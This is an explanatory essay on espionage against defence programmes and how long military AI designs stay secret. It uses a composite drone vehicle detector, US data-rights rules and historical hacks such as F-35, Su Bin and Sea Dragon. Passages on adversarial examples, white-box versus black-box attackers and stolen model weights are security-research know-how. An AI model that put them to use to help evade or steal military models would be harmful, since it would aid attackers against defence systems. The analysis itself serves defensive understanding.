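# Espionage and insider theft of defence programme data, and how long military AI designs stay secret

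## The parts of a military AI system and who holds them

Defence espionage is the taking of protected information about weapons and armed forces. Some spies break into computers from outside, while others are insiders, people with legitimate access who take or pass on data without permission. Between them, they have repeatedly taken design data from weapons programmes, including the F-35 stealth fighter. Armed forces now also buy artificial intelligence, mostly machine learning software, which learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. How long the design of such a system stays secret depends on what the design consists of and how many organisations have a copy.

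### One model, from footage to aircraft

This section uses the example of a model that finds vehicles in drone video. The example is a composite, but most of its steps have a counterpart in Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to label drone imagery. Maven has since become the US military's main AI system for analysing battlefield data and identifying targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Newsmax. The original problem was a glut of video. Analysts counted cars and people on screens and typed the counts into spreadsheets, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described it, and nobody looked at most of what the sensors recorded.

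Drones collect the footage, and engineers cut it into still frames. A person then draws a box around every vehicle in a frame and labels it with a name from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "tank". Each labelled frame is one training example, and a model needs a great many. Maven's vision models learned from millions of labelled images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

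Next the engineers choose an architecture. For images this is usually a stack of layers, each of which takes in a grid of numbers, multiplies them by its own stored numbers, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. The last layer outputs boxes, each with a name and a confidence score. In training, a computer runs a frame through the stack, measures the error between the resulting boxes and the ones the labeller drew, and adjusts every stored number slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The engineers then test the result on footage they had held back, shrink it to fit the onboard computer, and load it onto the aircraft. They retrain it when a new vehicle appears or winter comes.

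The trained model can be written as y = f(x; w), where x is a video frame and y is the list of vehicles in it. The architecture, f, consists of the layers, their sizes and how they connect. The weights, w, are the numbers learned in training. The training data consists of video frames paired with their correct labels, and training adjusts w to keep the total error on this data small. Running the model requires f and w but not the training data.

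A thief who gets only the training data can see how sharp the drones' cameras are, how high the drones flew, and often where and when. The labels show which vehicles the model can identify, and it is probably weaker on those with very few examples. The thief can also use the data to train a similar but not identical model.

The architecture is the least useful part by itself. It shows the image size, the number of classes and roughly how much computing power the aircraft carries, but it cannot detect vehicles without the weights, and builders often start from a published design. An unusual architecture can reveal more. For example, one that merged radar with infrared would show that the aircraft has both and uses them together.

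A model's weights are a long list of numbers, useless until someone works out which layer each belongs to. In practice, the weights file usually includes the layers' names and dimensions, so a thief who has it also has most of the architecture and can run the model. The file does not contain the training footage, but some information about the footage can be recovered. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists attacks that work out whether a given item was in the training set, or rebuild parts of that set, just by querying a finished model.

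### Who has a copy

Several kinds of organisation handle these files. A prime contractor signs with the government and hires subcontractors for parts of the work. Specialist firms label the data, and cloud providers rent out the computers. For the vehicle model, copies would typically be held as follows.

| Stage | New files | Who ends up with them |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Raw footage | The military agency and its cloud provider |
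| Labelling | Boxes and class names | The labelling firm and its workers, the prime contractor, the agency |
| Choice of architecture | Code and settings | The subcontractor that builds the model; the public, if the design is a published one |
| Training | Weights, including every intermediate version | The builder, the cloud provider, sometimes the prime contractor and the agency; a commercial AI laboratory, if the builder started from its model |
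| Installation | Shrunken weights and the software to run them | The firm that fits out the aircraft, maintenance depots, every aircraft |

Labelling can add the most people to those with access to a system's data. In October 2017 Google, then a Maven contractor, sent raw overhead images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a company that parcels out small tasks to online workers. The Intercept (2019) learned this from internal emails. An account executive at CrowdFlower confirmed the company's role and said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. CrowdFlower had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia. Nothing in the reporting shows that anyone in Russia saw a Maven image, and each worker on such a platform sees only a few frames. But six months after Maven began, people whom the Pentagon had presumably never vetted were viewing its images.

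Data labelling has since become more professional. Enabled Intelligence, a labelling firm in Virginia, holds a seven-year contract worth up to $708 million with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency for imagery, and that work feeds Maven. The firm is also offering a collection drawn from more than half a million hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine, with vehicles already labelled, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). Its chief executive, Peter Kant, said approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries could have it immediately. Since that covers more than thirty countries, the dataset is closer to a controlled product than a secret. Kant did not say where the footage came from or who had bought the dataset.

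The holders further up the chain have been hard to identify. Google did its Maven work through ECS Federal, a services company, so federal procurement records do not mention Google, the researcher Jack Poulson told Marketplace. Microsoft was the largest subcontractor on ECS Federal's Maven awards, according to The American Prospect. Poulson traced many of these relationships through the government's public contract summaries. The Pentagon later deleted the records of roughly $200 million of such contracts and, Poulson writes in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, cited national security exceptions when he asked why. Foreign intelligence services had time before the deletion to read the records and learn which firms to attack.

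Commercial AI laboratories are the newest holders. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The resulting prototypes became the basis of the tools now on its classified networks, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of released but heavily redacted paperwork. These are mostly general-purpose models that read and write text, rather than small vehicle detectors. OpenAI has said that it does not put its models on "edge" devices, meaning computers aboard the drone or vehicle, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* But analysts use such models alongside the detector. The laboratory that made a model keeps its weights on its own network, and any classified network that uses the model but is cut off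 from the internet needs a second copy.

The suppliers of military AI models change quickly. After a dispute over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon began replacing the company's models. By September 2026 it had moved about 90% of the classified work to other suppliers, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Each new supplier adds another network that stores weights in military use. Some new suppliers bring open models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron family, whose internal design anyone can inspect (TechSpot, *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*). With an open model, the only things left to steal are the data and retraining the military has added.

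### Rights in a file and possession of it

Whether the government has a copy of all this depends on its contracts. In American defence contracts, the government's right to use a file is separate from the contractor's duty to deliver it.

The government's rights depend largely on who paid for the work. If the government paid, it normally gets unlimited rights and may share the material with anyone. If the cost was shared, it usually gets government purpose rights and may pass the material to other firms, but only for government work. Technical data that a firm produced with its own money comes with limited rights, which keep it mostly inside the government. One exception, according to the Department of Defense's *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions*, is data needed for "operation, maintenance, installation, and training", for which the government gets unlimited rights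 whoever paid. "Training" here means training people, though lawyers writing in Law360 point out that the Pentagon has historically read the whole category very broadly.

The standard clauses do not require a firm to deliver anything, so each contract has to order the files specifically. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* quotes Pentagon guidance that licence rights are "of little value unless and until" the data arrives. The government can therefore have full rights to a labelled dataset whose only copy is on the labelling firm's server.

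In August 2025 the Pentagon issued advice on AI that tells officials who plan to retrain a model or move it to another platform to work out how they will secure rights to the training data, weights and documentation. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a line-by-line analysis by the lawyer Roland Trope, finds that the advice repeatedly returns to retraining. Models get worse as conditions change, and the Pentagon wants to be able to adapt them with or without the original builder. The listed aims include letting outside firms modify a system and passing it to coalition partners, and both are reasons to make more copies.

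Most of the companies, by contrast, treat the model as a trade secret and would rather sell access to it than hand over the file. Handing over source code or proprietary datasets is "far outside of the norm" for commercial AI firms, according to *Implementing Responsible AI* (2022), a white paper on licensing. It is not obvious which arrangement an adversary should prefer. Delivering the model spreads copies across depots, partners and rival contractors, while selling access leaves the weights on a company network that the Pentagon does not run.

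Ownership of the vehicle model is unclear because the government supplied the footage, a labelling firm added the boxes, and a subcontractor trained the weights on both, using an architecture it had funded itself. The National Law Review lists the ownership of such weights among the questions that increasingly cause disputes. The DoD Inspector General (2025) reviewed Air Force weapon programmes and concluded that the service had no reasonable assurance that it had obtained the rights it intended. A service that is unsure of its rights probably also lacks a full list of who holds the files.

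### Classes of protection

Controlled unclassified information is US government data that is not classified but that holders must still protect. It includes much of the technical data about weapons. Contractors often keep it on their ordinary company networks, where the known thefts have usually taken place. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "impact level", and level 5 is the highest for this kind of information. GenAI.mil, the chatbot platform open to all service members, runs at level 5, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

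Classified information is material that officials judge would damage national security if released. It has three grades (confidential, secret and top secret) and may travel only on networks kept apart from the internet, among people who have both a clearance and a need to know. Impact levels 6 and 7 apply to classified information. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed to bring models from seven companies onto these networks, according to Noury (2026), *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*.

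A special access programme is a classified programme with extra limits on who may know about it. A clearance is not enough to get in, because each participant needs individual approval. In some cases the government will not confirm that the programme exists. These limits mean that fewer engineers can work on the problem and fewer units can use the result.

The parts of one model can have different classifications. If Google followed the rules, the images that CrowdFlower's workers saw were unclassified. American rules allow officials to classify a compilation of individually harmless items, so a large labelled collection can be secret even if no single frame is. Weights trained on secret footage would normally be secret too. A commercial model starts as unclassified company property, and the original stays on the company's network after a copy is put on a classified one.

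### What an attacker knows

Researchers who study attacks on AI models grade them by how much the attacker knows beforehand.

White-box knowledge means that the attacker knows the model's complete architecture and weights. An enemy with this knowledge can run the vehicle detector in a laboratory and test camouflage against it for as long as it likes. NIST's stricter definition also includes the training data, and NIST treats white-box attacks as the worst case when testing a defence.

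Grey-box knowledge covers everything between white-box and black-box knowledge. The attacker may have the training data, or similar data, but not the weights, or may know only the architecture. Under NIST's wording, even a thief who has the complete model but not its training data has grey-box knowledge.

An attacker with black-box knowledge sees only the model's outputs. With a commercial service, these can reveal a lot, since anyone with an account can submit thousands of images and record the answers.

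NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only normal use of the system. This is true of a web service but much less so of a drone. An enemy cannot send test pictures to the model on board, but it can park a truck under netting and watch whether the drone turns towards it. Theft therefore matters more for military models than for public ones, because an enemy can learn so little by testing them from outside.

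The period of secrecy also starts at a different time for each part. Ukrainian drones have been filming the war since 2022. A model trained on that footage in the autumn of 2026 to recognise vehicles would have weights a few weeks old and data up to four years old, some of which several people would have handled before anyone planned the model. Retraining replaces the weights but reuses most of the footage. How long after each part is created should its owner expect an adversary to have it?

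## Three views of how long a design stays secret

Writers on protecting designs mostly argue about how to plan, and seldom estimate in months or years how long a design stays secret. Some would plan as if the enemy knows a design from its first day. Others think a government can keep a design secret for as long as it matters if it closes off access to the work before copies spread. A third group expects leaks and thinks a leaked copy does less damage than officials fear. Almost all of this writing concerns ciphers, aircraft or commercial software, so each argument needs checking against a military model such as the vehicle detector.

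A design's exposure is the moment an adversary obtains a usable copy of some part of it, whether or not the owner knows. The time to exposure is measured from when that part was created.

### Plan on early exposure

This advice began with military ciphers. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army has to teach its cipher to many clerks and print it in manuals, and a single captured manual exposes it permanently. The key is a short string of characters that the army can change the same day. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later summarised the principle as "the enemy knows the system", meaning that designers should assume the enemy will immediately become fully familiar with their system. Steven Bellovin, an American computer security researcher, recalls a former National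 Security Agency official telling him that one of the agency's centres assumed the first unit of every new device went to the Kremlin.

That assumption sets the time to exposure at zero. It is a basis for planning rather than a forecast, so nobody at the centre had to believe that the Kremlin really received every device. It is attractive because a designer who plans this way does not need to know the true time to exposure, which is usually impossible to find out.

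Machine learning researchers took up the principle after many of their defences against adversarial examples failed. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, such as a truck under netting with a pattern that the detector takes for a hedge. Other researchers quickly broke most of the proposed defences. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, blamed much of this on poor testing and advised testers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works. A defence that stops an attacker who has the weights will also stop one who does not, but a defence that stops an ignorant attacker may fail against an informed one. An earlier paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), demonstrated attacks on seven defences and proposed a slightly weaker minimum for testing, that the attacker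 should at least know the architecture and the training algorithm and be able to query the model.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep something secret if the owner can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for every input meet both conditions. Adding the same random numbers to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find them by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

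If a model's architecture is compared to a cipher and its weights to the key, the weights make a poor key by this standard because they are hard to replace. The Pentagon can retrain the vehicle detector, but that takes computers, staff and a new round of testing, and every aircraft has to receive the new file. Training footage is harder still to replace, because nobody can film the events of 2022 again. The weights do come close to meeting the second condition, since an enemy can hardly query a drone.

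Carlini and colleagues were writing about how to test a defence, so none of this shows that thieves come early. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) is closer to evidence. The Board advises the US Secretary of Defense, and a task force of 24 members spent 18 months on the study. The task force concluded that the Pentagon and its contractors had already suffered "staggering losses" of design information. It also sorted attackers into six tiers. The lowest two mostly use known software weaknesses, the middle two can find new ones, and the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating weaknesses in otherwise well-protected systems. Only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, had top-tier abilities, and the task force judged it impossible to defend fully against attackers at that level.

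The task force worried about the loss of technical plans, but also that the files showed how American forces fight, such as which steps a machine performs and which a person does. For the vehicle detector, the equivalent might be the confidence score below which an analyst checks the result. An adversary cannot rediscover such details in a laboratory, and the task force thought that having them shortened the development of countermeasures by years. That estimate is a judgement, as the task force could not find any existing measure of how secure a system is, let alone of how much time a theft saves.

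### Enclose the design from the start

The case for secrecy starts with the theft of data from contractors' ordinary networks. Moving the data to an air-gapped network, which has no internet connection, closes the easiest route in, and a special access programme limits how many insiders a spy could try to recruit.

Enclosure also cuts the number of organisations that hold a copy. Suppose that each holder has a 1% chance of losing its copy to a leak or theft in any year, independently of the others. The chance that n holders all keep it secret for t years is then 0.99 to the power of n × t. Over five years, that is about 8% with fifty holders and about 78% with five. The 1% is invented, and organisations that share software or suppliers do not fail independently. But the arithmetic illustrates why advocates want enclosure early. If a labelling firm received the footage in the first month,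 later enclosure won't cover that copy.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) applies this thinking to the most advanced commercial AI. He has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, and he would leave most AI development alone. For intermediate-risk models, he wants the state to enforce secrecy for the weights and for new algorithms and architectures. High-risk models would be kept in data centres that the government audits, and both the models and the methods of building them would be classified as state secrets. Staff would need clearances and continuous security training, and would take part in an insider threat programme that teaches people to notice colleagues who may be passing on data. Arnold notes that the United States already takes this level of precaution with nuclear facilities and cyberweapons.

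Drawing on a 2025 study by the firm Gladstone AI, he writes that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to AI companies' important intellectual property, including model weights and architectures. He argues that a government that waits until a model is obviously dangerous before building secure data centres will start too late, because the centres take years to build while new models arrive within months.

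The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion essay, reports that some experts believe nobody can currently use commercial security products to defend internet-connected systems against states. This is a reason to take such systems off the internet. The essay also cites experts who put Chinese AI only seven to ten months behind American AI at the time. If a thief would catch up unaided in ten months, a secret loses most of its value after that. Likewise, if engineers retrain the vehicle detector every few months, the weights need most protection until the next version replaces them, while the footage needs protection for much longer.

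The Defense Science Board task force thought that protecting every military system against top-tier attackers was neither feasible nor affordable. It recommended isolating a small part of the force instead. For example, 20 aircraft could be chosen by tail number from a fleet of hundreds and never share missions with the rest.

Enclosures also fail. In 2008 an infected flash drive compromised classified Pentagon networks. From the late 1970s Soviet intelligence collected every keystroke from 16 typewriters in American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad, and the United States found out only because another country's intelligence service tipped it off. A programme's owner can't tell whether its secret is safe or has been stolen without detection, so the successes of enclosure are hard to count. Military AI is also harder to enclose, because the detector is useless until it leaves the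 enclosure, and every drone that carries it over enemy territory also carries its weights.

### Expect leaks and doubt what they are worth

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, discussed reports that China had stolen more than 50 terabytes of data on American stealth fighters, radars, missiles and engines. In The Washington Post's *Is China’s Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), they disputed the idea that China could use the data to match the weapons, though they did not contest the theft itself.

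They argue that blueprints are of little use to a country without the laboratories, test ranges and specialists to interpret them, and building those costs much of what the theft was supposed to save. Blueprints are also incomplete because engineers rely on tacit knowledge, the know-how that documents do not record. The US Navy once lost the recipe for a material in its own warheads. Theft therefore helps most when the thief is "almost there" and stuck on one or two problems. In a longer journal article, *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), they add that weapons have become so complex that imitation is now harder, despite globalisation and better communications. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) continued the argument in the same journal with *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers*.

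Gilli and Gilli write about copying. Building a stealth fighter requires the factories, but detecting one or hiding from it may require much less. Gilli and Gilli and the Defense Science Board, which warned about countermeasures, can therefore both be right.

Computer security researchers have separately reached a similar position on AI. The strongest attacks on an image model use its gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, that shows how to change the pixels so that the model's error grows fastest. Calculating it directly requires the weights. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) cite abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics, and say this is why security staff have not prioritised defences against clever ones. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes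 the same point about software that watches a network for intruders. It argues that real attackers have no white-box access to the deployed model, and that there is no concrete evidence that anyone has ever used gradients to evade such software.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) has the best data on access, from a survey of 271 people working with AI in industry. Most of their companies either let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or gave outsiders no access. Academic researchers often assumed that attackers had more access, such as control over a large share of the training data or an unrealistic number of queries. Even so, all six attack types studied could apply to some real systems.

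Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, work out when hardening a model is worth the price. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy it loses when its builders harden it. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that attacks have no special effect on the hardened one, and that all errors cost the same. The ordinary model gets every attack wrong and a fraction 1 − A of everything else, so its error rate is

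p + (1 − p)(1 − A) = 1 − A + pA.

If an ordinary model has accuracy A and hardening lowers it by z, the hardened model's error rate is 1 − A + z. Hardening is worthwhile only if z is less than pA, where p is the share of inputs that are hostile. For example, if an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are hostile, the hardened version has to stay above 94.05% accuracy. Training a hardened model can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. The researchers consider white-box attacks, which require detailed knowledge of the model, generally impractical, because an attacker who knows that much about a company probably has easier ways to hurt it. A thief who steals a model also remains behind its owner, and regular retraining makes attacks go out of date.

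Raff and colleagues say they have the average company in mind. Their numbers would change in a war. If an enemy with the detector's weights used them to disguise half its vehicles, p would be 0.5, and hardening would improve accuracy by up to 47 points on the same assumptions. They also say hardened models are most useful after a break-in in which thieves took data, and when users hold the product and can take it apart. The second situation is much like that of a drone that comes down behind enemy lines, where the enemy can take its detector apart.

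The shortage of real-world gradient attacks is less reassuring for armed forces than for companies. Criminals had easier methods that worked. States also usually try simple methods first and hold back their best ones, as the Defense Science Board task force observed. A state that already had the weights would therefore probably still use crude attacks in peacetime.

### Holding more than one view

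The expected loss from theft can be written as P(t) × V(t), where P(t) is the chance that an adversary has a copy by time t and V(t) is the damage it can do with the copy from then on. Kerckhoffs's rule amounts to setting P at 1 and designing the system so that V is small. Arnold wants to lower P. Gilli and Gilli argue that V is already smaller than people think, at least for an adversary who wants to copy a fighter.

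These claims are about different quantities, so one person can believe several of them. Gilli and Gilli accept that China steals but doubt that it gains much. The Defense Science Board task force expected theft from most of the force but still wanted to isolate a small part of it. For the vehicle detector, it might be reasonable to treat the architecture as public, guard the footage because nobody can replace it, and expect the weights to stay secret only briefly. How much to spend on each depends on four questions on which the three camps disagree.

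### Four questions that divide them

The first disagreement is about how early theft comes. If intruders usually reached weapons programmes before the first test flight, advocates of enclosure would have to admit that in practice it comes too late. Planners who assume exposure on the first day would be paying for a precaution that many programmes do not need if most known thefts came years after the design was finished. Gilli and Gilli would look instead at how far the thief's own programme had got.

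All three camps argue from older technology, so it matters whether AI is easier to steal than an aircraft design. A fighter's design runs to a vast number of drawings, whereas a detector's weights can fit in one file. If that file usually works as soon as a thief loads it, Gilli and Gilli's argument about laboratories and tacit knowledge is much weaker for AI. If it works badly without the original cameras and the people who tuned it, their argument still applies. The main question for enclosure is how many copies of a model are needed during its working life, because protecting a few machines is feasible but protecting thousands of drones probably isn't.

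An experiment could largely settle how much a stolen copy of a detector's weights helps an attacker. One team would get the stolen weights and another only public information, and both would design camouflage. Testers would then fly the current detector, retrained since the theft, over the results. If the team with the weights did much better, that would be evidence against discounting leaks. If the teams did about equally well, testing against an informed attacker would still be good practice, but there would be less reason to spend heavily on guarding the weights.

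Whether protection makes theft less likely is the hardest question to answer. The ideal study would compare programmes of similar value but very different security. If special access programmes lost their designs about as fast as ordinary ones, Arnold's proposals would achieve little, and the money would be better spent on hardening and replacing models. If special access designs stayed secret several years longer, even a planner who assumes the worst should pay to enclose whatever is irreplaceable. Raw counts of known thefts could mislead in either direction, because tightly guarded programmes attract more capable thieves, who are harder to catch, but also have more people looking for thefts.

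## How early network intruders reached aircraft and weapons programmes

A theft can be early because the stolen files are new or because the weapon they describe is still years from service. Public accounts seldom give a file's age, but they usually include enough dates to work out how far the weapon was from service. In most known cases, the intruders broke into a contractor's ordinary network and took files that were, at least officially, unclassified.

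### The F-35

The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop the F-35 in October 2001. The first aircraft flew in December 2006, and in July 2015 the US Marine Corps became the first service to declare a squadron ready for combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2009 that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the aircraft's design and electronics. Its sources, mostly unnamed current and former officials, said that the intruders had been in the programme's computers since at least 2007 and that investigators kept finding signs of them into 2008. The intruders had entered through the networks of two or three companies helping to build the plane.

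The officials thought the intruders wanted the design, the performance figures and the electronic systems. The intruders had also reached the system that diagnoses maintenance faults in flight. Nobody could list the stolen files, because the thieves encrypted the data before sending it out. Investigators traced the connections to Chinese internet addresses, which is weak evidence by itself, since hackers often work through other people's computers. China's embassy replied that China forbids cybercrime, and Lockheed Martin said it knew of no breach of classified information.

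The same officials said that the most vital systems, such as flight controls and sensors, were out of reach because they sat on computers with no connection to the internet. But in January 2015 the German magazine Der Spiegel published slides from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, which the former contractor Edward Snowden had copied. According to one slide, Chinese hackers obtained the radar design, including the numbers and types of its modules, and detailed engine schematics. The radar's antenna is made of many small transmitting and receiving modules, and their number and power largely determine its range. The slide therefore describes the theft of sensor data, which the officials had said was protected.

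Both accounts could still be true. A supplier's drawing of an antenna might have been on an ordinary network while the radar's software was on an isolated one, or a later break-in might have taken the radar files. The published slides do not link the files to a particular intrusion. Another slide gives the total loss to Chinese hackers as 50 terabytes, across the F-35, the F-22 fighter, the B-2 bomber and other projects. This is probably the source of the figure that Gilli and Gilli discussed.

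Intruders could also reach the F-35 through Lockheed Martin's partners. In 2012 The Sunday Times reported that Chinese hackers had spent 18 months inside the network of BAE Systems, the British company that builds part of the aircraft, and had followed online meetings about it. The paper relied on an account of a BAE executive's remarks at a private dinner. In June 2013 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told a Senate hearing that he was reasonably confident about the protection of classified F-35 information but "not at all confident" about that of unclassified information.

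The earliest reported break-in came about six years after the development contract and about eight years before the Marines' squadron was ready. The conventional version had first flown shortly before. The short take-off version did not fly until June 2008, and the carrier version not until June 2010, so intruders were in the programme's computers before either had flown. Investigators can only date the intrusions they found, so the first theft may have been earlier.

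### Su Bin and the C-17

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade, pleaded guilty in an American court in March 2016, which makes his case much better documented than the F-35 intrusions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack*, he worked with two people in China from October 2008 to March 2014. He told them by email which people, companies and technologies to target. One of them would then break into a company's network and send back lists of the files and folders he could reach, and Su chose which to take. Su translated some of the stolen material into Chinese, and the three wrote reports for its recipients on its contents and value.

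Garrett Graff, who reconstructed the case for Wired in 2018, found that Su had highlighted 142 files in one listing of nearly 1,500 pages and 22 folders in another of about 6,000 pages. One of those folders held more than 2,000 files on the C-17, a large military transport aircraft made by Boeing. Most files on a contractor's network are of no interest to thieves of aircraft data, and an industry expert like Su could pick out the ones that were.

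The best-known figures come from one of the hackers' own reports, which the FBI quoted in its 2014 criminal complaint. The hackers claimed to have taken 630,000 files on the C-17, totalling 65 gigabytes, in about a year. They put the cost of the operation at 2.7 million yuan, roughly $400,000, compared with the $3.4 billion they said the United States had spent developing the aircraft. In another message the group wrote that F-35 material would let China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders". These claims were sales pitches. Su admitted that he was in it for the money, and his partners had good reason to make the haul look large and cheap.

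In their C-17 report, the hackers wrote that the files were on a part of Boeing's network that was normally isolated and connected to the rest only when project staff entered a code. They waited for a connection and copied the server's file list in one attempt. If this description is accurate, the barrier opened every working day and was much weaker than an air gap. The plea covers export-controlled military data, and the Justice Department's announcement does not mention classified files.

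Su also obtained material on newer aircraft. According to the Belfer Center's *Confronting China's Efforts to Steal Defense Information*, he obtained 220 megabytes of data on the F-22 and flight-test information for the F-35, and his reports went to the Chinese army's military intelligence department. It also claims that China used information Su had procured to build both of its stealth fighters, the J-20 and the J-31. The Justice Department's announcement covers only what Su took and sent, not how engineers used it. The J-20 first flew in January 2011, little more than two years after the conspiracy began.

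The thefts in this one case came at very different stages of the aircraft programmes. The C-17 had been in service since 1995, about 15 years before the theft, and the F-22 since 2005, while the F-35 was still in flight testing. Su's group evidently took whatever it could reach and sell, and the stage of the programme seems to have made little difference. Canadian police arrested him in the summer of 2014, and two years later an American judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

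### The Defense Science Board's list

In May 2013, The Washington Post published an unreleased part of the Defense Science Board's 2013 report to the Pentagon on cyber threats, a table of weapons designs and technologies that intruders had compromised. The table lists more than two dozen weapons systems, including the Patriot, THAAD and Aegis missile defences, the F/A-18 fighter, the V-22 Osprey, the Black Hawk helicopter, the Littoral Combat Ship, the C-17 and the F-35. Some had been in service for decades and others were still in development.

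The list also covers technologies, a few of them closely related to military AI. They are drone video systems, specific emitter identification (recognising an individual radio or radar set by small quirks in its signal), and vision-aided navigation and collision avoidance for small drones. All three predate the neural networks that armed forces now buy, but the tasks are similar to those of the vehicle detector. Each entry is a single line with no date or volume of data, so readers cannot tell whether the thieves obtained recordings, working software or a slide presentation. The Pentagon responded to the Post's story by denying that intrusions had eroded American capabilities.

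In the same month, Bloomberg published a more detailed account of a breach at one contractor, QinetiQ North America, whose products include bomb-disposal robots. Hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese military had access to its network for about three years from 2007. In one division, they searched source code and engineering data on at least 151 machines over 251 days and stole 20 gigabytes. They also targeted the software that controlled the company's robots. Of the older cases, this is the closest to the theft of an AI model, because the target was code that runs on a military machine.

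These intruders could stay in a network for years. In 2013 the security company Mandiant described a Chinese military hacking group that it had followed for seven years and that had taken data from more than 140 organisations. The group took almost 6.5 terabytes from one victim over ten months. By the Belfer Center's summary, it stayed in a network for nearly a year on average before anyone noticed, and its longest stay was four years and ten months. The average covers only victims that eventually found out, so including those that never did would raise it.

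### A small subcontractor in Australia

In July 2016 an intruder got into the network of an Australian aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees. The firm was four contracts removed from the Australian defence department, and one person ran its computers. Mitchell Clarke of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, described the case at a Sydney conference in October 2017, and the technology site ZDNet reported his talk.

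The intruder got in through a flaw in the firm's help-desk website, for which a fix had existed for a year, and planted a small program that gave remote control of the server. The firm used the same administrator password across its machines. Investigators also found that some of its internet-facing services still had their factory logins, such as "admin" for both the name and the password. Over the following months the intruder took about 30 gigabytes, including export-controlled data on the F-35, the P-8 patrol aircraft, the C-130 transport, a guidance kit for bombs and several Australian naval vessels. One file was a wireframe drawing of a new ship, detailed enough for a viewer to zoom in on the captain's chair.

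A partner organisation alerted the agency to the theft in November 2016, about four months after the break-in. The firm had not discovered it. The government described the data as commercially sensitive but unclassified, and did not publicly blame any country.

By then the F-35 had been in American service for a year and the P-8 for nearly three. The theft came late, but the firm would have been just as easy to break into in 2010. It was subject to American rules on export-controlled data, but these did not lead it to change its passwords. In a military AI programme, the equivalent would be a small labelling firm or the company that fits the trained model onto the aircraft's computer.

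### Sea Dragon

The Washington Post reported in June 2018 that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes of data from a US Navy contractor that January and February. The contractor, which officials did not name, worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, a research centre for submarines and underwater weapons. Much of the data concerned Sea Dragon, a secretive project that the Pentagon described only as fitting an existing weapon to an existing Navy platform. The stolen data also included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile that American submarines were to carry by 2020.

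According to the Post, the haul included signals and sensor data, information from submarine radio rooms about cryptographic systems, and the electronic warfare library of the Navy's submarine development unit. Such a library records the characteristics of radars and other transmitters so that a submarine's crew can identify the ones they detect. It is the closest thing in the public record to a labelled training set, because it pairs signals with names, which a model would need in order to learn to recognise radars.

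The case shows that foreign hackers could reach sensor data of military value on a contractor's network, but calling it a theft of training data would go too far. Nothing in the reporting connects the data with machine learning. The officials cited by the Post did not describe the form, age or quantity of the signals data, which might have been raw measurements from a test or a few plots in a report. The paper also withheld some details about the missile project at the Navy's request.

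The network was unclassified, but officials told the Post that the files were highly sensitive and could be considered classified when put together. The vehicle detector's footage could become secret in the same way.

The Sea Dragon data was also stolen early. The Pentagon had been funding the project since late 2015 and planned to begin underwater tests by September 2018. The hackers had copied the data more than six months before that deadline and about two years before the missile was due to enter service.

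### Drones, algorithms and research institutions

In February 2022 three US agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, warned that Russian state hackers had targeted American contractors with security clearances since at least January 2020. The contractors' work included missile development, aircraft design, surveillance, software development and data analytics. In some cases the hackers kept their access for at least six months. The agencies said the hackers had acquired sensitive unclassified information, but did not name the companies or programmes.

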